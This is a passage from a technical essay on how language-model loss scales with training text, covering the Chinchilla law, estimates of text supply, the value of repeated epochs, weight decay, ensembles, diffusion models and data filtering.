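| 100 trillion | 0.05 | 1.82 | 0.016 | 1.91 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.90 |

Each tenfold increase in text multiplies the original data term by 10<sup>−0.28</sup>, or 0.52, removing a little under half of what remains (57% with the refitted exponent). The successive gains are 0.085, 0.045, 0.023 and so on, and as in the toy model of repeated reading, their total has a ceiling, here 0.18. But each step requires ten times as much text as the one before, whereas every pass in the toy model required the same amount of work.

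A fall of 0.085 in loss means that the model gives the correct token a probability about 9% higher, on a geometric average. Even small differences in loss can accompany noticeable differences in ability. The original formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and the two models were seven points apart on MMLU.

Every row of the table also lies outside the range of the experiments, which stopped at 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests how well the formula extrapolates by fitting it to some of the original runs and predicting others. The formula describes the runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted and predicted runs widens. The figures for 100 trillion tokens are best read as rough guides.

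### What the irreducible loss is

*E* is the value at which a fitted curve levels off, and nobody has trained a model that reached it. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text", meaning the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor, but the fitted value may differ from that entropy for several reasons.

The estimate of *E* depends partly on how the formula is fitted. Reanalysing largely the same runs raised it from 1.69 to 1.82, and that change of about 0.13 is larger than the entire original data term at ten trillion tokens. The estimate also depends on the choice of text. DeepMind's mixture was 45% general web pages and 30% books, with smaller shares of news, code and other sources. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the same formula to C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and its constants imply an *E* of about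 1.87.

A fitted loss floor can depend on the training method as well as the corpus. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimated the loss that an unlimited number of parameters would reach on just 200 million tokens of text. Their estimate was 3.43 for a single model, 3.34 for the combined predictions of an unlimited number of separately trained models, and 3.27 for the same combination with adjusted training settings. These limits aren't estimates of *E*, because they include the extra loss from having so little text.

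Claude Shannon made the classic estimate of the entropy of English in 1951. He had a reader guess each letter of a passage until the guess was right, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. From this he calculated that a reader who could see the previous 100 letters faced between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty per letter. In 1978, Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet on the next letter instead, and arrived at about 1.3 bits. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii extrapolated the performance of neural networks in 2018 and got 1.12 bits.

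An *E* of 1.69 is 2.44 bits per token, or 0.61 bits per character at about four characters per token. The refitted value gives 0.66. Both are near the bottom of Shannon's range, but the comparison is rough because Shannon's alphabet had only 26 letters and a space, and because token length varies with the text and the tokenizer.

Measured losses are firmer evidence because a predictor's average loss on a source of text can't be lower than the source's entropy, so each measured loss puts an upper bound on that entropy. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla's loss was 0.67 bits per byte on a sample of web pages, where a byte is roughly one character of English. That is about half the figure that Cover and King's bettors achieved. Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code and 1.11 on a collection of generated mathematics problems, so no single figure applies to all text.

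The answers to the mathematics problems, like the prime factors of 8,633, follow from the questions, but a model that cannot do the calculation quickly enough is still uncertain about them, and this uncertainty adds to its loss. If a whole family of models shares the same weakness, the fitted *E* can include this added loss. *E* then resembles Finzi and colleagues' time-bounded entropy more than Shannon's entropy. "Irreducible" here means that making the same kind of model larger and giving it more of the same kind of text would not reduce *E*.

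### Why the returns follow a power law

Hoffmann and colleagues offered only a partial explanation. Theoretical results for simpler networks, and for methods that learn from one small batch of examples at a time, suggest exponents of about one half, but the measured exponents were clearly lower.

A more intuitive explanation is that some facts come up in text much more often than others. Marcus Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) models a learner that memorises each fact the first time it appears and makes an error whenever it needs a fact it has not yet seen. Suppose the *i*-th most common fact comes up with a probability proportional to 1/*i*<sup>1+*a*</sup>. After *D* examples, the learner has probably seen the facts whose probability is above about 1/*D*, of which there are roughly *D*<sup>1/(1+*a*)</sup>. The facts it has missed are individually rare, but together they account for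 a share of future needs proportional to *D*<sup>−*a*/(1+*a*)</sup>, so the error rate follows a power law with *β* = *a*/(1 + *a*).

An exponent of *β* = 0.28 corresponds to *a* = 0.39. With ten times as much text, the learner then picks up about five times as many facts, but the error rate only falls by about half because the added facts are much rarer than the earlier ones. The number of facts learned grows as *D*<sup>1−*β*</sup>. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, learnable structure grows at the same rate with the size of a dataset.

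In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to skills. They supposed that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or "quanta", such as the ability to continue a numbered list. On this hypothesis, the model either has or lacks each unit, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. It may learn each unit abruptly, but the loss averaged over many units falls smoothly. The researchers demonstrated this with networks trained on artificial tasks of unequal frequency, which learned individual tasks suddenly while their overall loss followed a power law.

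The quanta model also predicts that the Chinchilla constants satisfy *β* = *α*/(1 + *α*) if each unit takes up a fixed amount of a language model's capacity. The original *α* of 0.34 predicts a *β* of 0.25, not far from the original *β* of 0.28. The refitted *α* of 0.35 predicts 0.26, but the refitted *β* is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. So the correction removed some apparent support for the theory, at least in its simplest form. The broader idea that a model learns rare things late does not depend on this relation.

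Both theories assume an endless list of things to learn. A fixed corpus has a finite number of sentences, and Hutter's learner can never learn a fact that none of them contains. With a finite list, its errors would eventually fall faster than any power law and then stop once it had learned everything on the list.

### Two meanings of diminishing returns

People who say that returns to text are diminishing may mean either that progress is following the power law or that it is falling short of it. Progress has followed the power law all along, and gwern said in the Econlib discussion of November 2024 that developers had used these laws to plan their models. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a one-line note on gwern's site, uses the phrase only for results worse than the known laws predict.

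There were rumours at the time that the next models from several companies had disappointed. gwern thought the rumours hinted at a shortfall of this second kind, but listed several possible causes, and the reports gave no way to tell which was right. Training might have failed for technical reasons. The loss might have fallen less than expected, or it might have fallen as expected without the usual improvement on tests. Or the new models might have used only ten times as much computation as their predecessors, while earlier leaps had used about a hundred times as much, in which case modest gains were to be expected.

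Developers need a reliable prediction of the loss to tell whether a small improvement is normal or a sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose a developer increases the training text of a 70-billion-parameter model from one trillion to ten trillion tokens, and the loss falls by 0.05. The original Chinchilla constants predict a fall of 0.085, which would suggest a problem, but the refitted constants predict a fall of about 0.05, in line with the result.

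### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the standard estimate of the supply of text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), and later revised it. They start from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each factor, they get a median of 510 trillion and a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They estimate 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach.

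Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that only 10% to 40% of web text is useful for training once duplicates are removed. They then adjust for the gain from training on that text several times, which gives an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens. They put an 80% chance on a single training run using all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. Their original forecast was that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date later because carefully filtered web pages had proved as good for training as books and scientific papers, and because some repetition of the training text had done little harm.

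The date of full use also depends on how developers train their models. Many use far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because a small model trained on more text is cheaper to run than a large one trained on less. If developers train at five times the recommended ratio, Villalobos and colleagues expect full use by 2027. The forecast has not changed much since. According to The Living Library, the AI Index Report 2026 still gives a range of 2026 to 2032.

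Epoch AI lists datasets of 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in April 2025. It finds that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year, whereas Villalobos and colleagues had put the growth at 2.4-fold. Starting from Qwen3, datasets would reach the estimated 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026 at the faster rate and in the autumn of 2027 at the slower one.

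The supply of web text grows far more slowly than the computation developers spend on pretraining. Kim and colleagues use figures of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for computation. Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Under the Chinchilla rule, four times as much computation requires twice as much text. At 3% a year, web text would take 23 years to double and 78 years to grow tenfold, and that tenfold increase would roughly halve the data term of the loss.

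Access to some web text is also shrinking. Nature reported in December 2024 that website owners had blocked automated collection of 20% to 33% of the tokens in the best and most widely used web sources, up from less than 3% a year earlier. Private messages and closed social networks hold perhaps another 1,000 to 2,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues think training on this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

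In July 2026, the Chinese business site TMTPost reported in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* that AI companies were buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million. If a book averages 100,000 words, a million books contain about 130 billion tokens, less than half a percent of Qwen3's dataset. Purchases on that scale make sense for the quality or rarity of the text, but they add little to the total amount of text.

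A developer who has run out of text can still build larger models. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if the dataset stayed at 300 trillion tokens while models kept growing, progress would level off after a gain equal to that from a hundredfold increase in computation with plentiful text. In the Chinchilla formula, the data term at 300 trillion tokens is 0.036 with the original constants and 0.011 with the refitted ones, so adding more similar text could reduce the loss by at most these amounts.

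## Returns from training again on the same text

A developer who runs out of text can train on the same text again. Doing so is the most direct test of the rereading argument, because each further pass, or epoch, adds computation but no new information. It also tests the third premise, that better understanding makes the next reading more productive. A model starts its second epoch far more capable than it started its first, so if the strong version of that premise held, the second epoch would bring a larger gain than the first.

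### Repeated text as a share of fresh text

Even fresh text brings diminishing returns, so the useful comparison is between a further epoch and the same amount of text that the model has never seen. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, makes this comparison with more than 400 models. For a few epochs the difference was small. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that went through 178 billion tokens once. Heavy repetition did more damage. Among smaller models that all processed 55 billion tokens, the average score on 19 language tests was 20.9 with fresh text, 20.6 with four epochs, 19.2 with 14 and 14.1 with 44. (On this scale guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.)

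To turn such results into a law, suppose that each epoch is worth a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, as in the toy model of repeated reading. A corpus of *U* tokens is then worth *U* + *rU* + *r*²*U* + ⋯, which never exceeds *U*/(1 − *r*). Muennighoff and colleagues use a smooth version of this sum:

*D*′ = *U*[1 + *R*\*(1 − e<sup>−*R*/*R*\*</sup>)]

Here *R* is the number of epochs after the first, *R*\* is a fitted constant, and *D*′ is the *effective data*, which replaces the number of tokens in the Chinchilla law. As *R* grows, the exponential term approaches zero and *D*′ approaches *U*(1 + *R*\*). The team estimated *R*\* at 15.4 from 182 runs, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.94. By this estimate, the effective data cannot exceed 16.4 times the size of the corpus, however often it is repeated.

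An encyclopedia of 5 billion tokens serves as an example. The last column of the table gives the part of the loss that, under the law, comes from limited text.

| Epochs | Equivalent fresh tokens | Data term of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 billion | 0.57 |
| 4 | 18.6 billion | 0.36 |
| 16 | 52.9 billion | 0.25 |
| 40 | 75.8 billion | 0.22 |
| 100 | 81.8 billion | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 81.9 billion | 0.21 |

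The first 16 epochs achieve about 90% of the reduction that unlimited epochs would.

The form of the equation guarantees a ceiling, though, and the measurements determine only its height. An equation in which epoch number *k* was worth *U*/*k* would have had no ceiling. The height is also less certain than its reported precision implies. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same equation to their own runs, they got an *R*\* of 7.8, or 14 with a different training setting. They got 24 on the runs that Muennighoff's team had published. So *R*\* depends on the training method as well as the text.

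### When further epochs do harm

A more serious fault is that the equation allows the loss to flatten out but never to rise, and in practice it does rise. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 93 models on 100 million tokens. The best had 20 to 60 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule recommends for that much text, and trained for 20 to 60 times as many epochs. Their loss was less than half that of a small model trained for one epoch. Even larger models and more epochs made the loss worse, though in some runs it rose at 200 epochs and later fell again. The team left most of the runs with rising loss out of the fit, reasoning that a developer can stop early or use a smaller model, and that better training settings would probably turn the rise into a plateau.

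In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could compare finished with a higher loss than a single-epoch run on the same text. No effective-data formula can describe such a run, because the lowest value it can assign to repeated text is zero.

Lovelace and colleagues therefore treat the harm as a separate quantity. Their law counts every repeated token as fresh in the data term and then adds a penalty:

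*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/[*U*(1 + *R*)]<sup>*β*</sup> + *PR*(*N*/*U*)

The new constant *P* measures how prone a training method is to overfitting. The penalty grows with each epoch, and it grows faster when the model is large relative to the text, because a larger model has more room to memorise. To fit the law, the team trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. On the runs that repeated text, the law, with one extra constant, explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four constants explained 99%. In that version, the penalty grows faster than the number of repetitions, so each epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before.

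The simple version gives the point past which repetition hurts. Another epoch helps as long as it lowers the data term by more than it raises the penalty, and the two effects balance when

(1 + *R*)<sup>1+*β*</sup> = *βBU*<sup>1−*β*</sup>/(*PN*)

With the team's constants, a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens reaches that point after about 8 epochs, and a model with a billion parameters after about 3.

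Chai and Xiong saw the same pattern directly. They trained models of eight sizes on the same billion tokens. The loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number of epochs stayed close to 4. This bears on the rereading argument because, at least with this training method, a system that keeps growing while its corpus stays fixed can make fewer and fewer useful passes over it.

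Their measurements also answer the question about the third premise. A second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as fresh text, depending on the model and the length of training. In every setting they tested, the average value of repeated text then fell with each further epoch, so later passes were less productive even though the model was better by then. Repeating each portion of the text several times before moving on gave a much higher loss than going through the whole corpus the same number of times.

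These results don't show what a reader would gain by taking notes or checking its conclusions, because each epoch repeats the same mechanical procedure. Chai and Xiong also trained all their models without weight decay, which turned out to be the setting that mattered most.

### Weight decay

*Weight decay* is a form of *regularisation*, a term for methods that discourage overfitting. It shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. Patterns that recur throughout the text keep moving the relevant parameters back away from zero, while the effect of a peculiarity in one passage tends to fade. Most developers set the strength of weight decay to 0.1, a habit that goes back to GPT-3 and to training runs that used most text only once.

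Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go on 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With the standard settings, training for too many epochs made the loss rise. Even after the team tuned the number of epochs separately for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay together with the number of epochs and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. For the larger models the best weight decay was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. The loss now fell steadily with size, following

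*L* = 0.05/*N*<sup>1.02</sup> + 3.43

where *N* is in billions of parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is predicted to be within 0.04 of the 3.43 that an infinitely large one would reach, so this limit does not rest on a long extrapolation. When the team repeated the procedure with different random starting points, their estimates of it varied by at most 0.02.

Lovelace and colleagues can explain the improvement in terms of their penalty. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut *P* from 0.023 to 0.007, about 70%. In the example above, the model with 250 million parameters could then use about 16 epochs instead of 8. Stronger weight decay helps only after enough repetition, and models that saw the text only once did worse with it at every level of computation. With 500 million tokens and a large amount of computation, the best configuration found using the law reached a loss of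 2.81 with strong weight decay and 2.90 without.

Much of the harm from repetition therefore came from a fault in the method. Muennighoff's team had guessed this when they left out the runs with rising loss. Correcting the fault made the loss level off instead of rising.

### Ensembles and distillation

Kim and colleagues found that training an *ensemble* was a better use of extra computation than making a single model larger. An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same text, whose scores for each possible next token are averaged to make one prediction. The models differed only in the order of their training text and their random initial states. Together, three models of 300 million parameters each achieved a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size.

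A likely reason is that text often contains several clues to the same answer. In a theory the team cites, a network tends to rely on whichever clue it learns first and learn little from the others. Networks that start differently learn different clues, and their average uses all of them. The tuning results fit this account. Large ensembles did best when each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, which made it overfit more than would be best for a model used alone.

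| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard settings, best result | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, tuned for use in an ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Only the first figure was measured. The others are values that fitted curves approach, and the last comes from fitting a curve to the limits of other curves.

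To express these gains as *data efficiency*, Kim and colleagues calculated how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. It would need 2.29 times as much text to match strong weight decay alone, and 5.17 times as much to match the final combination. Without any extrapolation to unlimited size, it would need 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

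An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. *Distillation* avoids most of that extra computation by training a single small model to imitate a larger one or an ensemble. The team had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model had a loss of 3.36, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the ordinary model.

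A single model with 300 million parameters could also train a better model of the same size and design in this way. This does not conflict with the data processing inequality, which limits how much information a model can contain but not how well the model uses it.

Lower loss also brought higher scores on three tests of science and everyday reasoning. Kim and colleagues chose their methods by loss alone and ran the tests only at the end, so they could not have tuned the methods to the tests. The best ensemble beat the best model with standard settings by 9% on average.

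They also tried the approach on mathematics. They continued training Meta's pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens from a mathematical corpus of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens, with the settings its designers had published, averaged 39.2%.

The team describes this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but several changes contributed to it. The starting model scored 24.3%, and ordinary training on the 4 billion tokens raised this to 30.6%. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised it to 34.5%, training for several epochs raised it to 35.8%, and only the last increase, to 40.6%, came from the ensemble. The model trained on 73 billion tokens had none of these improvements. It might well have scored higher with the same tuning, so the comparison probably overstates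 how much text the method replaces.

### Masked text and diffusion models

Another way to get more from a fixed text is to change what the model has to predict. An ordinary language model predicts the next token, while a *masked diffusion model* fills in tokens blanked out at random from a passage. Since the blanks fall in different places in each epoch, the same passage provides many different training examples.

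In 2025 this looked like a substantial advantage. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the effective-data formula to compare the two kinds of model and concluded that diffusion models made better use of repeated text. ("Autoregressive" is the technical name for predicting each token from the previous ones.)

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, suspected that the ordinary models in such comparisons had had too little weight decay. They trained both kinds on 100 million tokens. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

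| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's lead of 0.28 disappeared. It then appeared to trail by 0.06, but this does not prove that it is worse, because the loss calculated for diffusion models is only an upper bound. The two kinds of model also performed about equally at the other two sizes tested. Most of the reported advantage came from comparing a method that resists overfitting with one that lacked adequate protection against it.

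Diffusion models also overfit, but later. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the models' loss falls and then rises as the number of epochs increases. Their fitted law implies that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss rose. This is far more than the four epochs usually recommended, but it is an extrapolation.

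Masking seems to help a little even alongside strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token from both the normal text and a copy with random blanks. On 100 million tokens, this lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss from 3.347 to 3.317. With 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that the method is equivalent to having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text.

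The effect on ability is less clear. The largest reported improvement was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the model without masking scored 45%, worse than guessing, and the one with masking scored 55%. Most of the other changes were small.

To make the estimate, the team needed a better scaling law. In the Chinchilla law, the benefit of extra text is the same for a model of any size. In their experiments it grew with size, since a small model lacks the capacity to use the extra text. Their alternative, which they call SoftQ, combines the two constraints:

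*L* = *E* + [*A*/*N*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + *B*/*U*<sup>*ρ*/(1+*α*)</sup>]<sup>*α*/*ρ*</sup>

The larger term in the brackets dominates the result, and *ρ* sets how sharply the limiting factor changes from one to the other. The law's form comes from the quanta theory of scaling, in which either model size or the amount of text limits how many skills the model learns. The team fitted the law to runs with up to 300 million tokens and used it to predict results at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law.

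### The NanoGPT Slowrun

qlabs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned the problem into a public contest. Entrants train on the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on a shared set of held-out text wins. The main divisions limit computing time to between 15 minutes and two hours. The unlimited division allows up to 64 high-end processors for a week, about 100,000 times the computation of a simple one-epoch run.

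The contest began in February 2026 with a recipe based on Kim and colleagues' work. The recipe trained a single model of 2.7 billion parameters with a weight decay of 1.6, and was about 2.4 times as data-efficient as the reference method. By 19 March, qlabs had reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency, using an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total that matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

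| Date in 2026 | Main change in the unlimited division | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model | 3.402 |
| 27 February | Eight models | 3.264 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the one before | 3.126 |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some of their layers | 3.045 |
| 23 April | A larger ensemble and several design changes | 3.001 |

The April result was still the record in early May. It took about 2,200 processor-hours, roughly 350 times as many as the first entry. More than a third of the total improvement came on the second day, from averaging eight models. Later gains were smaller and usually took more computation, but they had not stopped.

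When many people compete on the same held-out text, some of the progress may be luck. Suppose the text has 10 million tokens, and two equally good models typically differ by about 1 in their loss on any single token. If these differences are independent, chance shifts the average difference between two models by about 0.0003. The best of 1,000 equally good variants would appear better by about 0.001. An error of that size casts doubt on the smallest records in the contest, one of which improved the loss by 0.002, but it cannot explain a fall of 0.4.

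A bigger concern is that the methods may suit only this amount and kind of text. Testing on new held-out text from the same source would not reveal that problem, and qlabs calls it an open question whether the winning techniques will work at larger scale.

The contest's held-out text is outside information, but a learner with a fixed corpus could hold out part of that corpus instead. Replacing the people who devised the methods would be harder. Each gain in the table came from a change in the learning procedure, while repetition under any one procedure soon stopped helping. To make such gains on its own by rereading, a system would also have to invent the better procedures.

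### What an asymptote shows

An *asymptote* is the value that a fitted curve approaches as model size or the number of models grows without limit. It is a property of one training method rather than of the text. Kim and colleagues lowered their estimate three times, from 3.43 to 3.17, and nobody has shown that it can't go lower.

But each of these limits is finite, and lowering them repeatedly does not show that the process can continue forever. The four reductions, from 3.75 to 3.17, total 0.58. Because loss has a floor, the total of all future reductions must also be finite.

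These limits are on loss, and a model might still gain abilities from its text without getting much better at predicting similar text. The experiments on repetition provide little evidence about this, because they measure results almost entirely by loss and include only a few simple tests of ability.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

Most of these experiments used very little text. Lovelace and colleagues' repeated runs had at most 800 million unique tokens, and their runs with up to 6 billion made only one pass. Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion when training from scratch. Qwen3's corpus of 36 trillion tokens is more than 20,000 times as large. Only the finding that about four epochs do little harm is supported by experiments with tens of billions of unique tokens, which Muennighoff's team ran.

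The computation required is one obstacle to using the stronger methods at full scale. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the largest model had seven parameters for every unique token. At that ratio, a model trained on a corpus of 30 trillion tokens would have 210 trillion parameters. Training it for eight epochs would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, around half a million times as many as Chinchilla needed, and would produce only one member of an ensemble.

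Kim and colleagues found similar exponents for all their methods as the corpus grew from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, which would imply that the fivefold gain in data efficiency stays roughly constant. But a constant gain in data efficiency lowers the loss by less as the corpus grows. At 200 million tokens, it lowered the loss by 0.58. At 30 trillion, the whole data term of the loss is only 0.069 with the original Chinchilla constants, and a fivefold gain would reduce it to 0.044. With the refitted constants, it would fall from 0.022 to 0.012. Such reductions could still matter for ability, but they are a small fraction of the gains in the experiments.

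The fitted laws also give widely different predictions beyond the range of the data. Kim and colleagues estimate that with unlimited text the loss would settle between 1.89 and 1.96. The SoftQ law of Xu and colleagues puts the irreducible loss at 0.306, and predicts a loss of about 1.0 for an infinitely large model trained on 10 trillion tokens. A loss of 0.306 per token is about 0.11 bits per character, far below the bottom of Shannon's range for English. Yet the law predicted losses at 400 million tokens very accurately, so a close fit on small corpora is weak evidence about the lowest achievable loss.

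## How the quality of the text changes the returns

The scaling laws for fresh and repeated text treat all tokens as equally useful. A web crawl mixes encyclopedia articles with advertisements, menus, lists of search keywords and many copies of the same page, so developers can get more from a crawl by choosing what to train on. They remove duplicates (*deduplication*), discard pages that a rule or a classifier rates as poor (*filtering*), and set the proportions of different sources (*mixing*). "Quality" here means how useful the text is for some purpose, which in practice is usually raising the trained model's scores on a set of tests.

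### From a web crawl to FineWeb-Edu

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) documents each step of one such process, which started from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

| Step | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extract the text, block adult sites, keep English pages and drop repetitive ones | 36 trillion |
| Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
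| Apply further rules about punctuation, short lines and repeated lines | 15 trillion (FineWeb) |
| Keep only pages that a classifier rates as educational | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) |

To find near-duplicates, the program computes 112 fingerprints for each page from its five-word sequences. Any one fingerprint matches between two pages with probability *s*, the share of all distinct sequences in the two pages that appear in both. The program sorts the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight match in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. This probability is 5% when *s* is 0.5, 77% when *s* is 0.75 and over 99.9% when *s* is 0.9.

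The team first removed duplicates across all the snapshots at once, working from the newest to the oldest. This left 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the models. In a 2013 snapshot, the tenth of the text that remained was worse for training than the nine tenths that the program had removed, and it contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. The remaining pages were absent from all later snapshots, and good pages probably tend to stay online longer. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot worked better.

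Meta's Llama 3 70B model scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value to schoolchildren. A much smaller classifier learned to predict these scores and then rated all of FineWeb. Keeping only the pages that scored at least 3 left 9% of the tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, four times as many.

Penedo and colleagues trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. The educational text raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, where guessing gives 25%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. But the FineWeb-Edu model was worse at predicting text from Reddit and the web in general.

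### Quality depends on the purpose

Mixing datasets can make up for some of these weaknesses. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered crawl with more conversational text. FineWeb-Edu led to better results on exam questions, and DCLM to better results on everyday reasoning. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on exam questions and kept some of DCLM's advantage on everyday reasoning.

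*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method for selecting training pages to suit chosen tests, by ranking the pages on their similarity to the test questions. Selecting for MMLU produced a model that scored 53% on MMLU and 51% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage. Selecting for HellaSwag produced a model that scored 29% on MMLU and 62% on HellaSwag.

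When the researchers selected text for ten tests together, models trained on it needed about a fifth of the computation to reach the same average score as models trained on the lightly cleaned crawl. But on 39 other tests, the resulting model scored 44.2, while a model trained on DCLM's selection scored 46.3. A large gain on the tests used to select the text can therefore overstate the gain in general ability.

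### How much better text has contributed

An experiment from September 2026 compared the gains from better text with those from better model design. The researchers took one published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on the combinations of recipe and corpus, with up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per run. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the corpora from OpenWebText (about 9 billion tokens from pages linked by Reddit users) to UltraFineWeb (a heavily filtered crawl). They scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

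Efficiency here means how little computation training takes to reach a given score. Training on the 2025 corpus took 12.0 times less computation than training on the 2019 corpus, and training with the 2025 recipe took 3.7 times less than with the 2019 recipe. At this scale, a model that follows the Chinchilla ratio trains on only about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains, so most of the newer corpora's advantage came from their content rather than their size.

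The two figures are less exact than they look. Multiplied together, they imply a 44-fold gain, but changing both the recipe and the corpus multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The researchers trained most of the 49 combinations only once at the scale where they compared them all, and the tests are noisy. The tests also favour ordinary English prose. Models trained on the Pile, a varied corpus that includes medical papers, patents and computer code, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText.

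Scale is a bigger limitation, since Chinchilla used about 59,000 times as much computation as the largest of these runs. Many improvements to model design help by keeping large training runs stable, which small runs cannot show. Small models also probably gain more than large ones from carefully chosen text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that better data accounts for most progress in AI software, but calls the estimates in this area very uncertain.

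### Quality against quantity

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with plenty of computation has to repeat it sooner. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem with models that match images to captions. A popular filter kept the best 10% of 128 million image-caption pairs. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set was 7.5 percentage points ahead of the one trained on the unfiltered set. After about 450 million, when the first model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the second was ahead.

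Suppose, for example, that a corpus has 10 billion tokens of good text and 90 billion of mediocre text, that a mediocre token is worth half as much as a good one, and that each epoch is worth 94% as much as the one before, the rate Muennighoff's team estimated. The table gives the value of training, measured in billions of fresh, good tokens.

| Tokens processed | Good text only | All the text |
|---|---|---|
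| 10 billion | 10 | 5.5 |
| 100 billion | 77 | 55 |
| 250 billion | 131 | 131 |
| 1 trillion | 166 | 423 |
| Unlimited | 167 | 917 |

The strict filter speeds up early progress but lowers the maximum gain. An uneven mixture does better than the approach in either column. After 11 epochs, another pass over the good text is worth about half as much as the first, so it makes sense to start adding mediocre text then. With this schedule, training on 250 billion tokens is worth about 151 billion. The example leaves out the harm from overfitting that Lovelace and colleagues measured. Including it would make the strict filter fall behind earlier.

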